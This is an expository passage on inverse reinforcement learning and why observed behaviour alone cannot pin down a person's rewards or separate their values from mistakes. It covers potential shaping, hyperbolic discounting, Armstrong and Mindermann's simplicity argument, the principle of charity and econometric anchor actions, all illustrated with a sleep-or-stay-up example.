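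The identified set is larger for perfect optimisers. To construct a reward in this set, we choose any value for each state and give each optimal action exactly the reward needed to produce that value. Every other action can have any reward below the level that would make it equally good.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

The deposits explain why every reward function in a soft chooser's identified set ranks policies correctly as long as the environment stays the same. Along any sequence of states, each deposit cancels against its refund, leaving only Φ of the starting state, so every policy's total changes by the same amount. If the person starts rested, the total for staying up every night is still −0.916 with the shaped rewards. If they start tired, it rises by 2, from −2.302 to −0.302, and the total for sleeping every night also rises by 2.

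Skalse and Abate also prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by some combination of potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. Soft choice leaves the shaping and redistribution undetermined but fixes the scale of the rewards relative to the variation in the person's choices, so it reveals slightly more than is needed to rank policies.

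### When the environment changes

If the person takes the pill that prevents tiredness, only the immediate rewards matter. The original rewards then predict that they will stay up on 56% of evenings. With the shaped rewards, staying up has a disadvantage of 0.765, and the prediction falls to 32%. The reward function in the last column of the table predicts 50%. We can get any prediction strictly between 0% and 100% by varying Φ(tired), so the observed behaviour does not narrow the prediction.

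Advice goes wrong in the same way. With the pill, staying up every night is the best policy under the original rewards, for a total of 0.47. An app that had learned the shaped rewards would advise the person to go to bed every night, for a total of 0.

This is consistent with the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, who proved that potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment. Their version adjusts the reward according to the state that follows. The reward for staying up when rested is then −0.765 if the person wakes up tired, but remains 0.235 if they wake up rested. With the pill, this version correctly predicts 56%. The error appears when the analyst records −0.765 as the reward for staying up, whatever happens next. Before the pill, nobody had seen this person stay up and wake up rested, so the data could not determine the reward for that outcome.

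Skalse and Abate show that, when rewards may depend on the next state, this problem arises after any change in how actions lead to states, however small and even if it affects only one state. Some reward functions that fit the old behaviour equally well will then have different best policies in the new environment. To measure how bad this can get, they define a distance between reward functions that ignores differences due to shaping, redistribution and scale. It is 0 if two reward functions rank policies identically and 1, its maximum, if they rank them in reverse order. A small distance guarantees that someone who optimises the wrong reward function loses little. After any change of dynamics, however, the distance between reward functions that fit the observed behaviour can reach 1, whatever that behaviour was.

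The same is true if we change the discount factor, in any environment where actions affect what happens next. Suppose an adviser thinks the person is short-sighted and wants to give tomorrow a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.5. With the original rewards, the best policy is still to stay up when rested and sleep when tired. Now let Φ(tired) be −2, which gives staying up when rested a reward of 1.235 and sleeping when tired a reward of −2, and again leaves the observed behaviour the same. But to the adviser, one late night followed by an early one is worth 1.235 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.565, so the adviser would tell the person never to stay up. This happens because the deposits were calculated for a discount factor of 0.5 and no longer cancel at 0.9.

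### How much the worst case tells us

A distance of 1 means that some of the fitting reward functions are badly wrong in the new environment, but not that a learning method will choose one of them. When the environment changes only slightly, a reward function must also have extreme values to be badly wrong. Suppose the pill works on only one night in a hundred. The reward function shaped with Φ(tired) = 2 then in effect undervalues staying up by 0.01, and its prediction for rested evenings is wrong by less than half a percentage point. Increasing the error from 0.01 to 1 would require a Φ(tired) of 200, which would give sleeping when tired a reward of 200 and staying up when rested a reward of −99.765. An analyst might reasonably reject such extreme rewards as implausible for a person.

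Skalse and Abate describe how to make this kind of reasoning precise. If the true reward function is probably simple, or zero almost everywhere, and the learning method looks for reward functions of that kind, then the disagreement that matters is among those reward functions. They leave a detailed analysis to future work. Any reassurance from such an analysis would come from prior knowledge about people, since the extreme reward functions fit the behaviour equally well. The reassurance would also be weaker for large changes. With a pill that always works, a Φ(tired) of only 2 was enough to move the prediction from 56% to 32%. Observing the person in more than one environment can also shrink the identified set.

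### People who change their minds

The results so far assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay reduces the weight of a reward by the same factor. Behavioural research suggests that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), for some positive k. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), Skalse and Abate extend their analysis to hyperbolic discounting.

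Their example is a gym membership. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step −16, and enjoying the benefits one step later 30. At any point before exercising, the person can go home for a reward of 0. Let k be 1, so that the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. At first, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, which is better than going home. Once the person has joined, exercise is immediate and the benefits are one step away, so exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1 and they would rather go home. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never leads to such reversals, a result that goes back to the economist Robert Strotz in 1955.

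For people who discount in other ways, perfect rationality can mean several things, and Skalse and Abate define three. A *resolute* person sticks to the original plan, so they join and exercise. A *naive* person plans to exercise, joins, and then goes home. A *sophisticated* person foresees that they would go home, so they never join. With exponential discounting, all three would behave identically. To infer rewards from a hyperbolic discounter, an analyst must therefore know both k and which of the three types the person is.

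Suppose the analyst does know, and the person is a naive soft chooser. Joining has an apparent value of 1 and exercising, once they have joined, an apparent value of −1, both compared with 0 for going home. So they join 73% of the time, and 27% of those who join go on to exercise. Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour like this determines the rewards up to a modified form of potential shaping. (They prove a similar result for sophisticated people but not for resolute ones, whose choices may depend on how much time has passed as well as on the state.)

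Another person likes having a membership (a reward of 1) and enjoys exercising (a reward of 4) but suffers from the after-effects (a reward of −10). Once they have joined, exercising is worth 4 − 5 = −1 to them. When they are deciding whether to join, exercising has a weighted total of 2 − 3.33 = −1.33, so they plan to go home after joining, and joining is worth 1. They therefore also join 73% of the time and exercise 27% of the time once they have joined.

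An adviser who wants to give consistent advice has to discount exponentially, say with a factor of 0.9. For the original person, exercising after joining is then worth −16 + 27 = 11, so the adviser should urge them to do it. For the other person, who behaves identically, it is worth 4 − 9 = −5, so the adviser should tell them to go home.

With an exponential discounter, the adviser could avoid this problem by using the person's own discount factor. A hyperbolic discounter doesn't have one, so the adviser has to get a discount factor from elsewhere. Skalse and Abate prove that if this factor differs from the weight the person gives to the next step, every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy. The proof covers almost every environment that is certain to end within a fixed number of steps. If k is 1, the adviser can match the weight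 of the next step by using a factor of 0.5. But a reward two steps away then has a weight of 1/4 for the adviser and 1/3 for the person, and in some environments that difference leaves the best policy unidentified.

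## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

So far the analyst has known the person's planner exactly and has had to infer only the rewards. With real people, the analyst knows neither. The person in the example stays up on 20% of tired evenings, either because they want to or by mistake, and good advice depends on which it is.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, isolates this difficulty in what he calls the easy goal inference problem. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what they would do after any sequence of observations. He considers even this version wide open.

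With a perfectly accurate model of a person's behaviour, a machine can only imitate them, mistakes included. To do better, it needs an error model to identify which parts of the behaviour to drop, and therefore which to keep. This is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair". Better predictions normally make a better model, but predictive accuracy can't help us choose an error model, because the table of the person's behaviour already predicts everything they do.

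A crude model of human error is good enough in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, where people act more or less rationally and make simple mistakes. Christiano doubts that such a model would be good enough for designing a city or running a company. Describing all the ways people fall short of rationality may be as hard as describing their behaviour completely. Christiano also suspects that progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question of how to separate values from mistakes wasn't well defined than to answer it.

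### Planner–reward pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalise this worry as theorems. They write the planner as a function p that turns a reward function R into a policy π. A planner–reward pair (p, R) is *compatible* with π if p(R) = π. To set aside problems of limited data, they assume the analyst knows the policy and the environment perfectly.

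Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p makes the two compatible, meaning that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. In the example, this planner returns the policy of staying up on 50% of rested evenings and 20% of tired ones, whether the person loves or hates late nights. So if we know nothing about the planner, behaviour puts no restriction on the reward function.

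Armstrong and Mindermann then single out three pairs, which they call degenerate, that fit any policy but that nobody would accept as an account of a person. The first combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero for everything, so the person wants nothing and acts out of pure habit. The second combines a *greedy* planner, which takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each action the person takes and 0 for the alternatives, so the person is perfectly rational and wants only to do what they do. The third reverses the second. Its planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does, so every choice is a mistake.

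For a planner p, let −p be the planner that does with R what p would have done with −R. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), because the two minus signs cancel. So if any pair (p, R) fits the behaviour, including the true pair, then (−p, −R) fits it too.

In the example, negation gives a person whose reward for staying up is −0.235 when rested and 1.151 when tired. Their planner is soft choice in reverse. They choose each action with probability proportional to e^(−Q), so they take the worse option more often. On a tired evening, staying up is worth 0.693 to them and going to bed −0.693, so they would much rather stay up, but they go to bed 80% of the time.

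All five pairs in the table produce 50% and 20%. Because the person's choices vary, the greedy planner here is a soft chooser that ignores tomorrow, and the reward for each action is the logarithm of that action's probability.

| Planner | Sleep when rested | Stay up when rested | Sleep when tired | Stay up when tired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft choice | 0 | 0.235 | 0 | −1.151 |
| Soft choice in reverse | 0 | −0.235 | 0 | 1.151 |
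| Ignores rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.223 | −1.609 |
| Greedy in reverse | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.223 | 1.609 |

An app that used the rewards in the second row would advise the person to stay up every night. Starting from a rested evening, that routine earns a total of 0.916 under those rewards but −0.916 under the original ones, the lowest total of any routine.

### Watching in more environments

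Observing the person under new conditions can remove the ambiguity from potential shaping. If we give them the pill that prevents tiredness and they stay up on 56% of evenings, we can rule out the shaped rewards that predicted 32%. Armstrong and Mindermann explain that observing a perfect optimiser in a rich enough set of environments leaves only harmless differences, such as a constant added to every reward.

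The pill does not distinguish the person from their mirror image. With the pill, staying up lowers the mirror person's reward by 0.235 and has no later effect, and since they lean towards the worse option, they too stay up on 56% of evenings. The two minus signs cancel in every environment, so an analyst cannot tell the pairs apart by observing more environments. The pill doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs either, because an analyst can rebuild each of them from whatever the person does with the pill. Watching people do tasks with known goals is a different kind of evidence, because it fixes the reward instead of varying the environment.

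*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites this result as one reason to learn from people's feedback instead of their demonstrations. But giving feedback is also behaviour, and the same ambiguity about the sign of the reward arises when some raters may be choosing the answers they consider worse.

### What the ambiguity can cost

Armstrong and Mindermann show that an agent that can't tell which reward function is right also can't find a policy that does tolerably well under all the candidates. They measure how badly a policy does by its *regret*, which is the most total reward any policy could earn under a given reward function minus the total the agent's policy earns. Whatever policy the agent follows, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function that it can't rule out.

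For any reward function R, let M and m be the highest and lowest totals a policy can earn. If the agent's policy earns G, its regret is M − G. Under −R every total changes sign, so the best possible total is −m, the agent earns −G, and its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, whatever G is, so at least one of them is at least (M − m)/2. Choosing the R for which M − m is largest gives the theorem.

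In the example, the best routine from a rested evening earns 0.313 and the worst −0.916, so the two regrets always add up to about 1.23.

| Advice | Regret under the original rewards | Regret under the negated rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Stay up only when rested | 0 | 1.23 |
| Sleep every night | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Stay up every night | 1.23 | 0 |
| Toss a coin once between the first and last rows | 0.61 | 0.61 |

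No advice can bring both figures below 0.61, and the coin achieves this only by being equally bad for both people.

Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved this bound in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), for machines whose reward signal may be wrong. Their example is a household robot that receives a high reward for standing in the shower. That reward may be faulty, but if the robot bakes cakes instead, the reward for baking may be the faulty one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a related theorem that gives the loss as a proportion. If an agent doesn't know which of two places is rewarded, it can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half the reward it could have received. One of the reviewers for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that published Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, thought that extending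 the bound from corrupted rewards to unknown planners took little work, and that the paper's real contribution was its argument about simplicity.

Worst-case bounds also have limited practical meaning. An agent that gave the mirror person a probability of one in a thousand could give advice suited to the original person and expect to lose almost nothing. But the agent can't get that probability from Bayes's rule alone. To calculate how likely the observed behaviour is under given rewards, we have to average over planners, P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p)P(p), which requires prior probabilities for the planners.

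### Why simplicity does not help

When several hypotheses fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 could continue with any number, but 10 is the sensible guess. Machine learning has several "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method works well on all conceivable problems, and a preference for simplicity is the standard way around them. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference doesn't work for separating a person's values from their mistakes.

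They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing. A string of a million nines has low complexity, since one line of code can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has high complexity, because the program has to contain the record. A prior based on this measure halves a hypothesis's probability for every additional bit in its shortest program.

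No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Running the pair's planner on its reward function produces the policy, so a program for the pair needs only a short addition to become a program for the policy.

Converting the policy into a degenerate pair takes just as little code. Given a program for the policy, one line defines a planner that always returns it, and another attaches a reward of zero. The greedy pair needs a line that searches for the highest reward and a line that checks whether an action is the one the policy takes. Suppose, for illustration, that the policy takes a million bits and each conversion takes 100. Then every compatible pair needs at least 999,900 bits and each degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,100, so the degenerate pairs are at most 200 bits longer than the simplest compatible pair.

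Negating a pair adds even less complexity, because it takes only two minus signs, one in front of the planner's input and one in front of the reward function. Negating twice restores the original, so neither pair can be much simpler than the other. A preference for simple explanations therefore gives no substantial reason to favour the original pair over the negated one, which describes someone who hates their own conduct.

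"Not much simpler" still allows a difference large enough to matter. A difference of 10 bits makes the shorter hypothesis 1,024 times as probable as the other, and the theorems don't rule out a difference that large. If the mirror pair were 10 bits longer in some programming language, an agent using that language would dismiss it. In another language, the mirror pair might be the shorter one. If the initial odds were wrong, the agent would never discover it, because the two pairs predict exactly the same behaviour.

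### What is proved and what is conjectured

The proofs cover the first theorem, the regret bound, the near-minimal complexity of the degenerate pairs, and the small amount of complexity that negation adds. The last two results hold for any programming language in which a few basic operations take little code, such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing the signs of both.

To show that simplicity favours the wrong answer, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the *reasonable* pair to be clearly more complex than the degenerate ones. By "reasonable" they mean compatible with human judgements about what is rational. They state this claim as a conjecture and argue for it informally, because formally defining a reasonable pair would come close to solving the whole problem.

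Part of the argument is that human error is complicated. In experiments on anchoring, people changed how much they would pay for goods after reading out the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An adequate planner has to reproduce such differences for every bias, product and person. People also disagree about what counts as an error. Slovic and Tversky found that people gave different answers about which choice was rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Even the order of questions in a survey can change what people say about their own values. A planner-reward pair that settled all these questions would contain information about who settled them. Finally, people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years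 without finding one.

These arguments do not prove the conjecture. They show that the reasonable pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than human behaviour, which is also complex. If brains contain something like wants that feed into something like a planner, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might generate that behaviour from the reasonable pair. The degenerate pairs, which are built by copying the behaviour, would then need slightly longer programs.

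The best reply is that a reasonable pair contains a detailed record of the person's mistakes as well as their behaviour. From such a pair we can calculate how far each choice falls short of the best one available. The degenerate pairs make this calculation trivial, because they count either nothing or everything as a mistake. A reasonable pair must therefore take more bits to describe than a degenerate one, unless some short program can derive the record of mistakes from the behaviour. Nobody has found such a program, which is evidence for the conjecture but doesn't prove it. A NIPS reviewer found the equivalent assumption in the submitted version strong and unjustified, but raised the paper's score after reading the rebuttal.

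Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity does not clearly favour the reasonable pair, because that pair is then about as simple as the degenerate pairs and its own negation.

### Other measures of simplicity

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their result is false in some languages. One could design a language in which the reasonable pair is the single character 0 and every other pair is very long. But the designer would first have to know which pair is reasonable, so the language would already contain the judgement about values that simplicity was supposed to replace.

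Ignoring running time may also seem wrong, because a brain has to make decisions quickly. The greedy pair looks slow because its planner finds the action with the highest reward by running the whole policy once for every possible action. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that add the running time, or its logarithm, to the program length. The pair with zero rewards is unaffected, because its planner doesn't use the rewards and takes no longer than the policy. They also sketch a way to speed up the greedy pair. If the planner receives the reward function as source code, it can detect that the code is a wrapper around the policy and run the policy only once.

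Limiting the complexity of only one component doesn't work either, because the reward function is trivial in one degenerate pair and the planner is trivial in the other two. Requiring the two components to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but we could construct another that meets the requirement. We would divide the situations into two groups, treat the person as acting from habit in one and as a greedy optimiser in the other, and adjust the division until the complexities match.

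Readers of Armstrong's informal version of the argument proposed rules closer to common sense. One pointed out that someone who uses a kitchen knife to make a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves, gives good evidence against many of the absurd reward functions. Another suggested requiring that the planner achieve its rewards much better than chance. Armstrong accepts that such rules exclude a great deal, including the degenerate pairs, but doubts that a few rules are enough, because so many other wrong reward functions remain. A plausible rule can also lead to a wrong conclusion. If human activity is making some catastrophe more likely than random behaviour would, an analyst who assumes that people are good at getting what they want may conclude that they want the catastrophe.

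### Looking inside the head

The theorems concern behaviour, and a brain scan might reveal what behaviour doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds one particular pair of tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and think, based on his manner, that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but neither explanation requires a perverse planner. The planners differ only in how Alice estimates the odds.

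If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below 50%. We could then tell which version she was, as long as the variable labelled "chance of winning" represented her chance of winning. Neurons have no labels, so someone has to decide which activity is a belief, which is a desire and which is a mistake.

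Sometimes even an agent's full code is not enough to determine its values. Armstrong imagines an agent whose entire program is to keep pressing one button until an outsider presses a special switch, and then to press another button instead. The switch may be a kind of coercive brain surgery that stops the agent from pursuing its goal. It may also free the agent from a tiresome obligation so that it can do what it wants, or change which button gives it pleasure. The same interpretations are possible when an advertisement makes a real person buy a product.

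Knowing how evolution produced the human planner is not enough to separate values from mistakes. Many apparent errors could be sensible shortcuts for a brain with limited time and energy in the conditions of our ancestors, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that this approach treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not. Christiano similarly concludes that the most likely principled answer to what the human brain optimises is something like reproductive success, rather than the values we were trying to find.

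Armstrong's *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* responds to a critic who objects that this argument mistakes a feature of the notation for a feature of people. A temperature scale can run upwards or downwards, and neither version is simpler, but some things are still hotter than others. In the same way, the critic argues, people really do like happiness more than agony, even though we can flip the signs in a model. Armstrong replies that a person's having a certain preference is an interpretation we adopt for a purpose, not a fact about the person. The critic's view is compatible with the theorems, since it relies on feelings as well as behaviour. But anyone who uses feelings as evidence must still assume that a particular brain state is a liking and not an aversion, which is much harder to specify for a machine than to believe about other people.

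### Whether this is ordinary underdetermination

Every scientific theory has rivals that fit the same data. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong describes a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push all the particles exactly as Einstein's equations predict. Any experiment that refuted Einstein's equations would also refute the angel theory, so no experiment could tell the two apart. The ambiguity about values might seem no more worrying.

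Armstrong answers that the angels are harmless because both theories make the same predictions, and we use the theories to make predictions. Two accounts of a person can also predict the same behaviour, but a machine trying to help that person would pursue different goals depending on which account it used. A comment on the essay gives two accounts that both fit someone who drinks coffee every day and has never tried heroin. On the first, they would prefer to drink less coffee and drink it only because they can't wake up without it. On the second, they would enjoy heroin and are making a mistake by not trying it.

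Physicists, however, use their theories for more than predicting what will happen. They divide the world into laws and starting conditions so that they can work out what would have happened if things had been different. A degenerate division is possible here too, with no starting conditions and a single law that lists every event in history. It fits all the data but is useless for such questions. If Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning about simplicity were correct, it might also imply that physicists who prefer simple theories would end up with something like this division, but they don't seem to.

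This is a good reason to doubt the conjecture that the reasonable pair is the more complex one, but it doesn't affect the theorems. Physicists can often find out what would have happened under different conditions by setting up those conditions and looking. The analyst of values is given all such answers at the start, because a complete policy includes what the person would do in every situation. No further experiment on behaviour will show whether the person's actions were good for them.

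### How people read one another

People infer what others want every day, and those others often confirm that the inference is right. In *Is my result wrong*, Armstrong explains this by supposing that evolution gave us all similar capacities for empathy. Two people watching a third reach similar conclusions about what that person wants, and the third reaches a similar conclusion by introspection. We are also good at using these conclusions to predict one another, because our ways of understanding and predicting people evolved together.

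On this explanation, the theorem still applies to people, and they agree because they start from the same unstated premises about what counts as a value or a mistake. Observation alone cannot supply these premises, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. They compare the point to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

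Shared assumptions work well in familiar circumstances, and Armstrong agrees that people who want to understand each other should keep trusting their instincts. But these assumptions vary somewhat between cultures. For example, Americans tend to explain someone's actions by their character, whereas Indians give more weight to the circumstances. The assumptions may also fail in situations unlike those in which they evolved, including ones that a powerful AI might create.

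Programmers often build such assumptions into their systems without noticing. To make a program that detects clickbait, they collect examples of headlines that people click on even though they don't really want to read the articles, and adjust the program until its output looks right. The clicks are observable, but the programmers use their own empathy to decide which articles readers didn't want. Adjusting the program to fit these judgments adds a theory of what readers value, though it may feel like debugging. Armstrong expects programs made this way to do badly on unfamiliar material.

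### The principle of charity

Philosophers have found the same problem in translating a completely unknown language. W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that the word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit". Such a part is present whenever a rabbit is, so the speaker would use the word on the same occasions either way. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct. Armstrong takes a similar view of preferences, but the theorems hold whether people have definite values that their behaviour doesn't reveal or no definite values at all.

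Donald Davidson, Quine's student, thought that an interpreter has to begin with charity. Lander University summarises this charity as two principles. We should look for logical consistency in the speaker's thoughts, and we should assume that the speaker is responding to the same features of the world that we would in their place.

David Lewis (1974) extended the problem from language to the whole mind in *Radical interpretation*. He imagines that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl, including his history and what would cause him to do what, and asks how those facts determine his beliefs, desires and meanings. These facts include far more than a record of his behaviour, but Lewis still needs further principles to interpret him. One, a form of charity, is to credit Karl with the beliefs and desires that we would have had in his place. Another is to choose beliefs and desires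 that make sense of what he does.

Together these principles rule out all the absurd pairs in the example. We can reject the mirror person because someone who longs to stay up but goes to bed on 80% of tired evenings is not acting sensibly given what they want. We can also reject the person who wants nothing and the one who wants only to do whatever they do, because our desires would be different in their place.

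Charity depends on the assumption that other people are like us, so it is least reliable where they differ from us or share our mistakes. An interpreter who doesn't enjoy late nights may treat someone's real preference for them as a mistake. If people generally underestimate how tired they will feel the next day, an interpreter who does the same will attribute too many late nights to preference. Richard Grandy's alternative, the principle of humanity, is to assume that the other person's beliefs are related to reality much as ours are. We can then attribute to them the errors we would have made ourselves, but only if we already know which of our own beliefs are errors.

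## Choosing assumptions that single out one answer

The principle of charity gives an interpreter only a rough idea of what to assume about other people. Economists who estimate preferences write each assumption as an equation, which shows how much it adds to the data and whether the person's choices could contradict it. Most of this work assumes that the planner is soft choice, which rules out the mirror person. Choices can't confirm this assumption because, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out, every policy that gives each action some chance fits soft choice under some reward function. If we accept soft choice and take beliefs and the discount factor as known, the analyst of the person who sleeps or stays up still needs one more number in each state.

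### Why regularisation is not enough

The tempting shortcut is regularisation, and the standard version is Tikhonov's method. Among all candidate answers x, it chooses the one that minimises

(misfit to the data)² + λ × (size of x)²,

where λ is a small positive number. This works well when the problem is instability. With one instrument measuring x + y and another measuring x + 1.01y, a change of 0.01 in the second reading moved the answer from (6, 4) to (5, 5). With λ = 0.01, Tikhonov's method gives about (5, 5) for both readings. If the truth is (6, 4), the analyst can take more precise readings, reduce λ and get as close to (6, 4) as they like. But if the only instrument measures x + y, the method gives x = y = 10/(2 + λ). This approaches (5, 5) as λ shrinks, and no improvement in the instrument will bring it closer to (6, 4).

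The same problem arises with rewards as with x and y when there is only one instrument. Many reward functions would lead the person to stay up on 50% of evenings when rested and 20% when tired. The one with the smallest sum of squares gives 0.136 for sleeping and 0.186 for staying up when rested, and 0.508 and −0.829 when tired. It predicts that the person would stay up on 51% of evenings with the pill that prevents tiredness, but the true figure is 56%. We have no reason to think that people's rewards have a small sum of squares.

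Penalising absolute values instead of squares favours reward functions with many zeros, but in this example it doesn't give a single answer. The original rewards for staying up, 0.235 and −1.151, tie with a reward function that gives 0.470 for sleeping when tired, −0.916 for staying up when tired and 0 for both actions when rested. In both cases, the absolute values add up to 1.386. Ng and Russell's maximum margin rule involves a similar preference. Rawat and Rust explain that it gives the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior, which also favours zeros.

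Maximum entropy chooses among policies, not rewards. It finds the most random policy that matches a list of average features, such as the number of late nights, then expresses the reward as a weighted sum of those features. If the list includes a separate feature for every state and action, many sets of weights produce the same policy. Any uniqueness in the reward therefore comes from the choice of features. *IRL Identification Boundaries*, part of the documentation for the econirl software package, makes a similar point about IQ-Learn, a method that adds a penalty to choose one reward function from those that fit. The documentation calls the result a "penalty preference".

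A Bayesian analyst can start with a prior over reward functions and update it. For any two reward functions r₁ and r₂, Bayes's rule gives

P(r₁ | data) / P(r₂ | data) = [P(data | r₁) / P(data | r₂)] × [P(r₁) / P(r₂)].

If both reward functions produce the same policy, the data are equally probable under both, so the first ratio on the right is 1 and the odds between them never change. Suppose each of the four rewards has an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The original reward function is then five times as probable as the one shaped with Φ(tired) = 2, both at the start and after a million evenings.

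The data rule out reward functions that predict policies other than the one observed. Before any data, this prior gives a 95% range of 6% to 94% for the share of evenings spent up with the pill. Unlimited data narrow that range to between 30% and 72%. If we double the prior's standard deviation, the final range is 15% to 86%, so its width depends on the prior however long we watch. The most probable answer is the one Tikhonov's method gives, but the posterior also shows how much remains uncertain.

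### Fixing the reward of one action

The classical econometric solution is an *anchor action*. In each state s, the analyst picks an action and assumes its reward g(s) is known. The action is usually a default, such as doing nothing, with a reward of 0.

According to the anchor-action theorem, which Kang credits to Magnac and Thesmar, the anchor action's reward, the policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor together determine all the other rewards. The theorem requires that the person take the anchor action at least some of the time.

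To apply the theorem to the example, we take sleeping as the anchor and give it a reward of 0 in both states. We start from the observed 50% and 20%, a discount factor of 0.5, and the knowledge that sleeping leads to being rested and staying up to being tired. Soft choice implies that Q(s, a) = V(s) + ln π(a|s). For sleeping, the definition of Q also gives Q(s, sleep) = 0 + 0.5 V(rested). Setting the two equal gives

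V(s) = 0.5 V(rested) − ln π(sleep|s).

This equation contains no unknown rewards, so we can solve it in each state:

V(rested) = 0.5 V(rested) − ln 0.5, so V(rested) = 2 × 0.693 = 1.386

V(tired) = 0.5 × 1.386 − ln 0.8 = 0.693 + 0.223 = 0.916.

The values of sleeping follow:

Q(rested, sleep) = 1.386 + ln 0.5 = 0.693

Q(tired, sleep) = 0.916 + ln 0.8 = 0.693.

The log odds of staying up give the difference between the two actions:

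Q(rested, stay up) = 0.693 + ln(0.5/0.5) = 0.693

Q(tired, stay up) = 0.693 + ln(0.2/0.8) = −0.693.

Finally, we subtract the discounted value of being tired tomorrow:

r(rested, stay up) = 0.693 − 0.5 × 0.916 = 0.235

r(tired, stay up) = −0.693 − 0.5 × 0.916 = −1.151.

These are the rewards the example began with. The same steps work in larger problems, where the equation for V becomes a system of linear equations with one unknown per state. econirl's *Identification and Anchors* gives the proof for any known anchor reward, not only 0. The system always has exactly one solution, because each application of the equation shrinks any error by the discount factor.

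### Convention or assumption

Economists disagree about how strong an assumption an anchor is. Kang calls it "a normalization, not a restriction", meaning it sets the zero point of the scale without limiting the preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call the same assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor leads to wrong rewards and possibly wrong predictions, even though the model fits perfectly.

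We can test both positions by changing the anchor. One alternative is to assume that staying up is worth 0 in both states. Another generalises the anchor to a *reference policy* μ with a known average reward in every state:

Σ μ(a|s) r(s, a) = g(s).

An ordinary anchor is a reference policy μ that always takes the same action. Other choices of μ give different assumptions, even when g is 0 in each case. If μ chooses between the options by coin toss, the assumption is that their rewards average to 0 in each state. If μ is the person's own policy, the assumption is that their present behaviour has an average reward of 0 in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that any such assumption determines the rewards uniquely.

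| What has a reward of 0 in each state | Sleep when rested | Stay up when rested | Sleep when tired | Stay up when tired | Evenings up with the pill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping | 0 | 0.235 | 0 | −1.151 | 56% |
| Staying up | 0.458 | 0 | 1.844 | 0 | 39% |
| A coin toss, on average | 0.056 | −0.056 | 0.749 | −0.749 | 47% |
| Present behaviour, on average | −0.042 | 0.042 | 0.260 | −1.042 | 52% |

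All four reward functions reproduce 50% and 20% exactly, so the choices could never refute any of the assumptions. Kang is right that an anchor excludes no behaviour. The four also give the same comparison of any two routines, as long as actions have the same consequences as before. But they give different answers about the pill, as Rawat and Rust warn.

For some changes, however, all four reward functions still give the same predictions. Suppose a fine for every late night lowers the reward for staying up by 1 in both states. Each reward function then predicts that the person will stay up on 29% of rested evenings and 9% of tired ones. The fine changes each reward function by the same amount and doesn't alter what follows from each action, so the differences between the reward functions still cancel. The predictions also stay identical if one of several actions is banned, for the same reason.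 The choice of anchor is only a convention when the analyst wants to fit behaviour or predict the effects of changes like these. It becomes a substantive assumption if the consequences of actions or the discount factor change, or if the analyst wants to know how much the person enjoys something.

Even then, part of the anchor is a convention. If sleeping is really worth 3 in both states, every inferred reward is 3 too low, but all predictions of behaviour are still correct. The predictions go wrong when the error differs between states. If sleeping is worth 0 when rested and 2 when tired, the true figure with the pill is 32% rather than the predicted 56%. An analyst who anchors sleeping at 0 in both states is therefore claiming that the person finds going to bed no more pleasant when tired than when rested, which many people would deny. In *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete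 Choice Models*, Abbring and Daljord (2018) also set the reference action's reward to 0. They note that data can't refute this choice without further restrictions, but that it may still affect counterfactual predictions.

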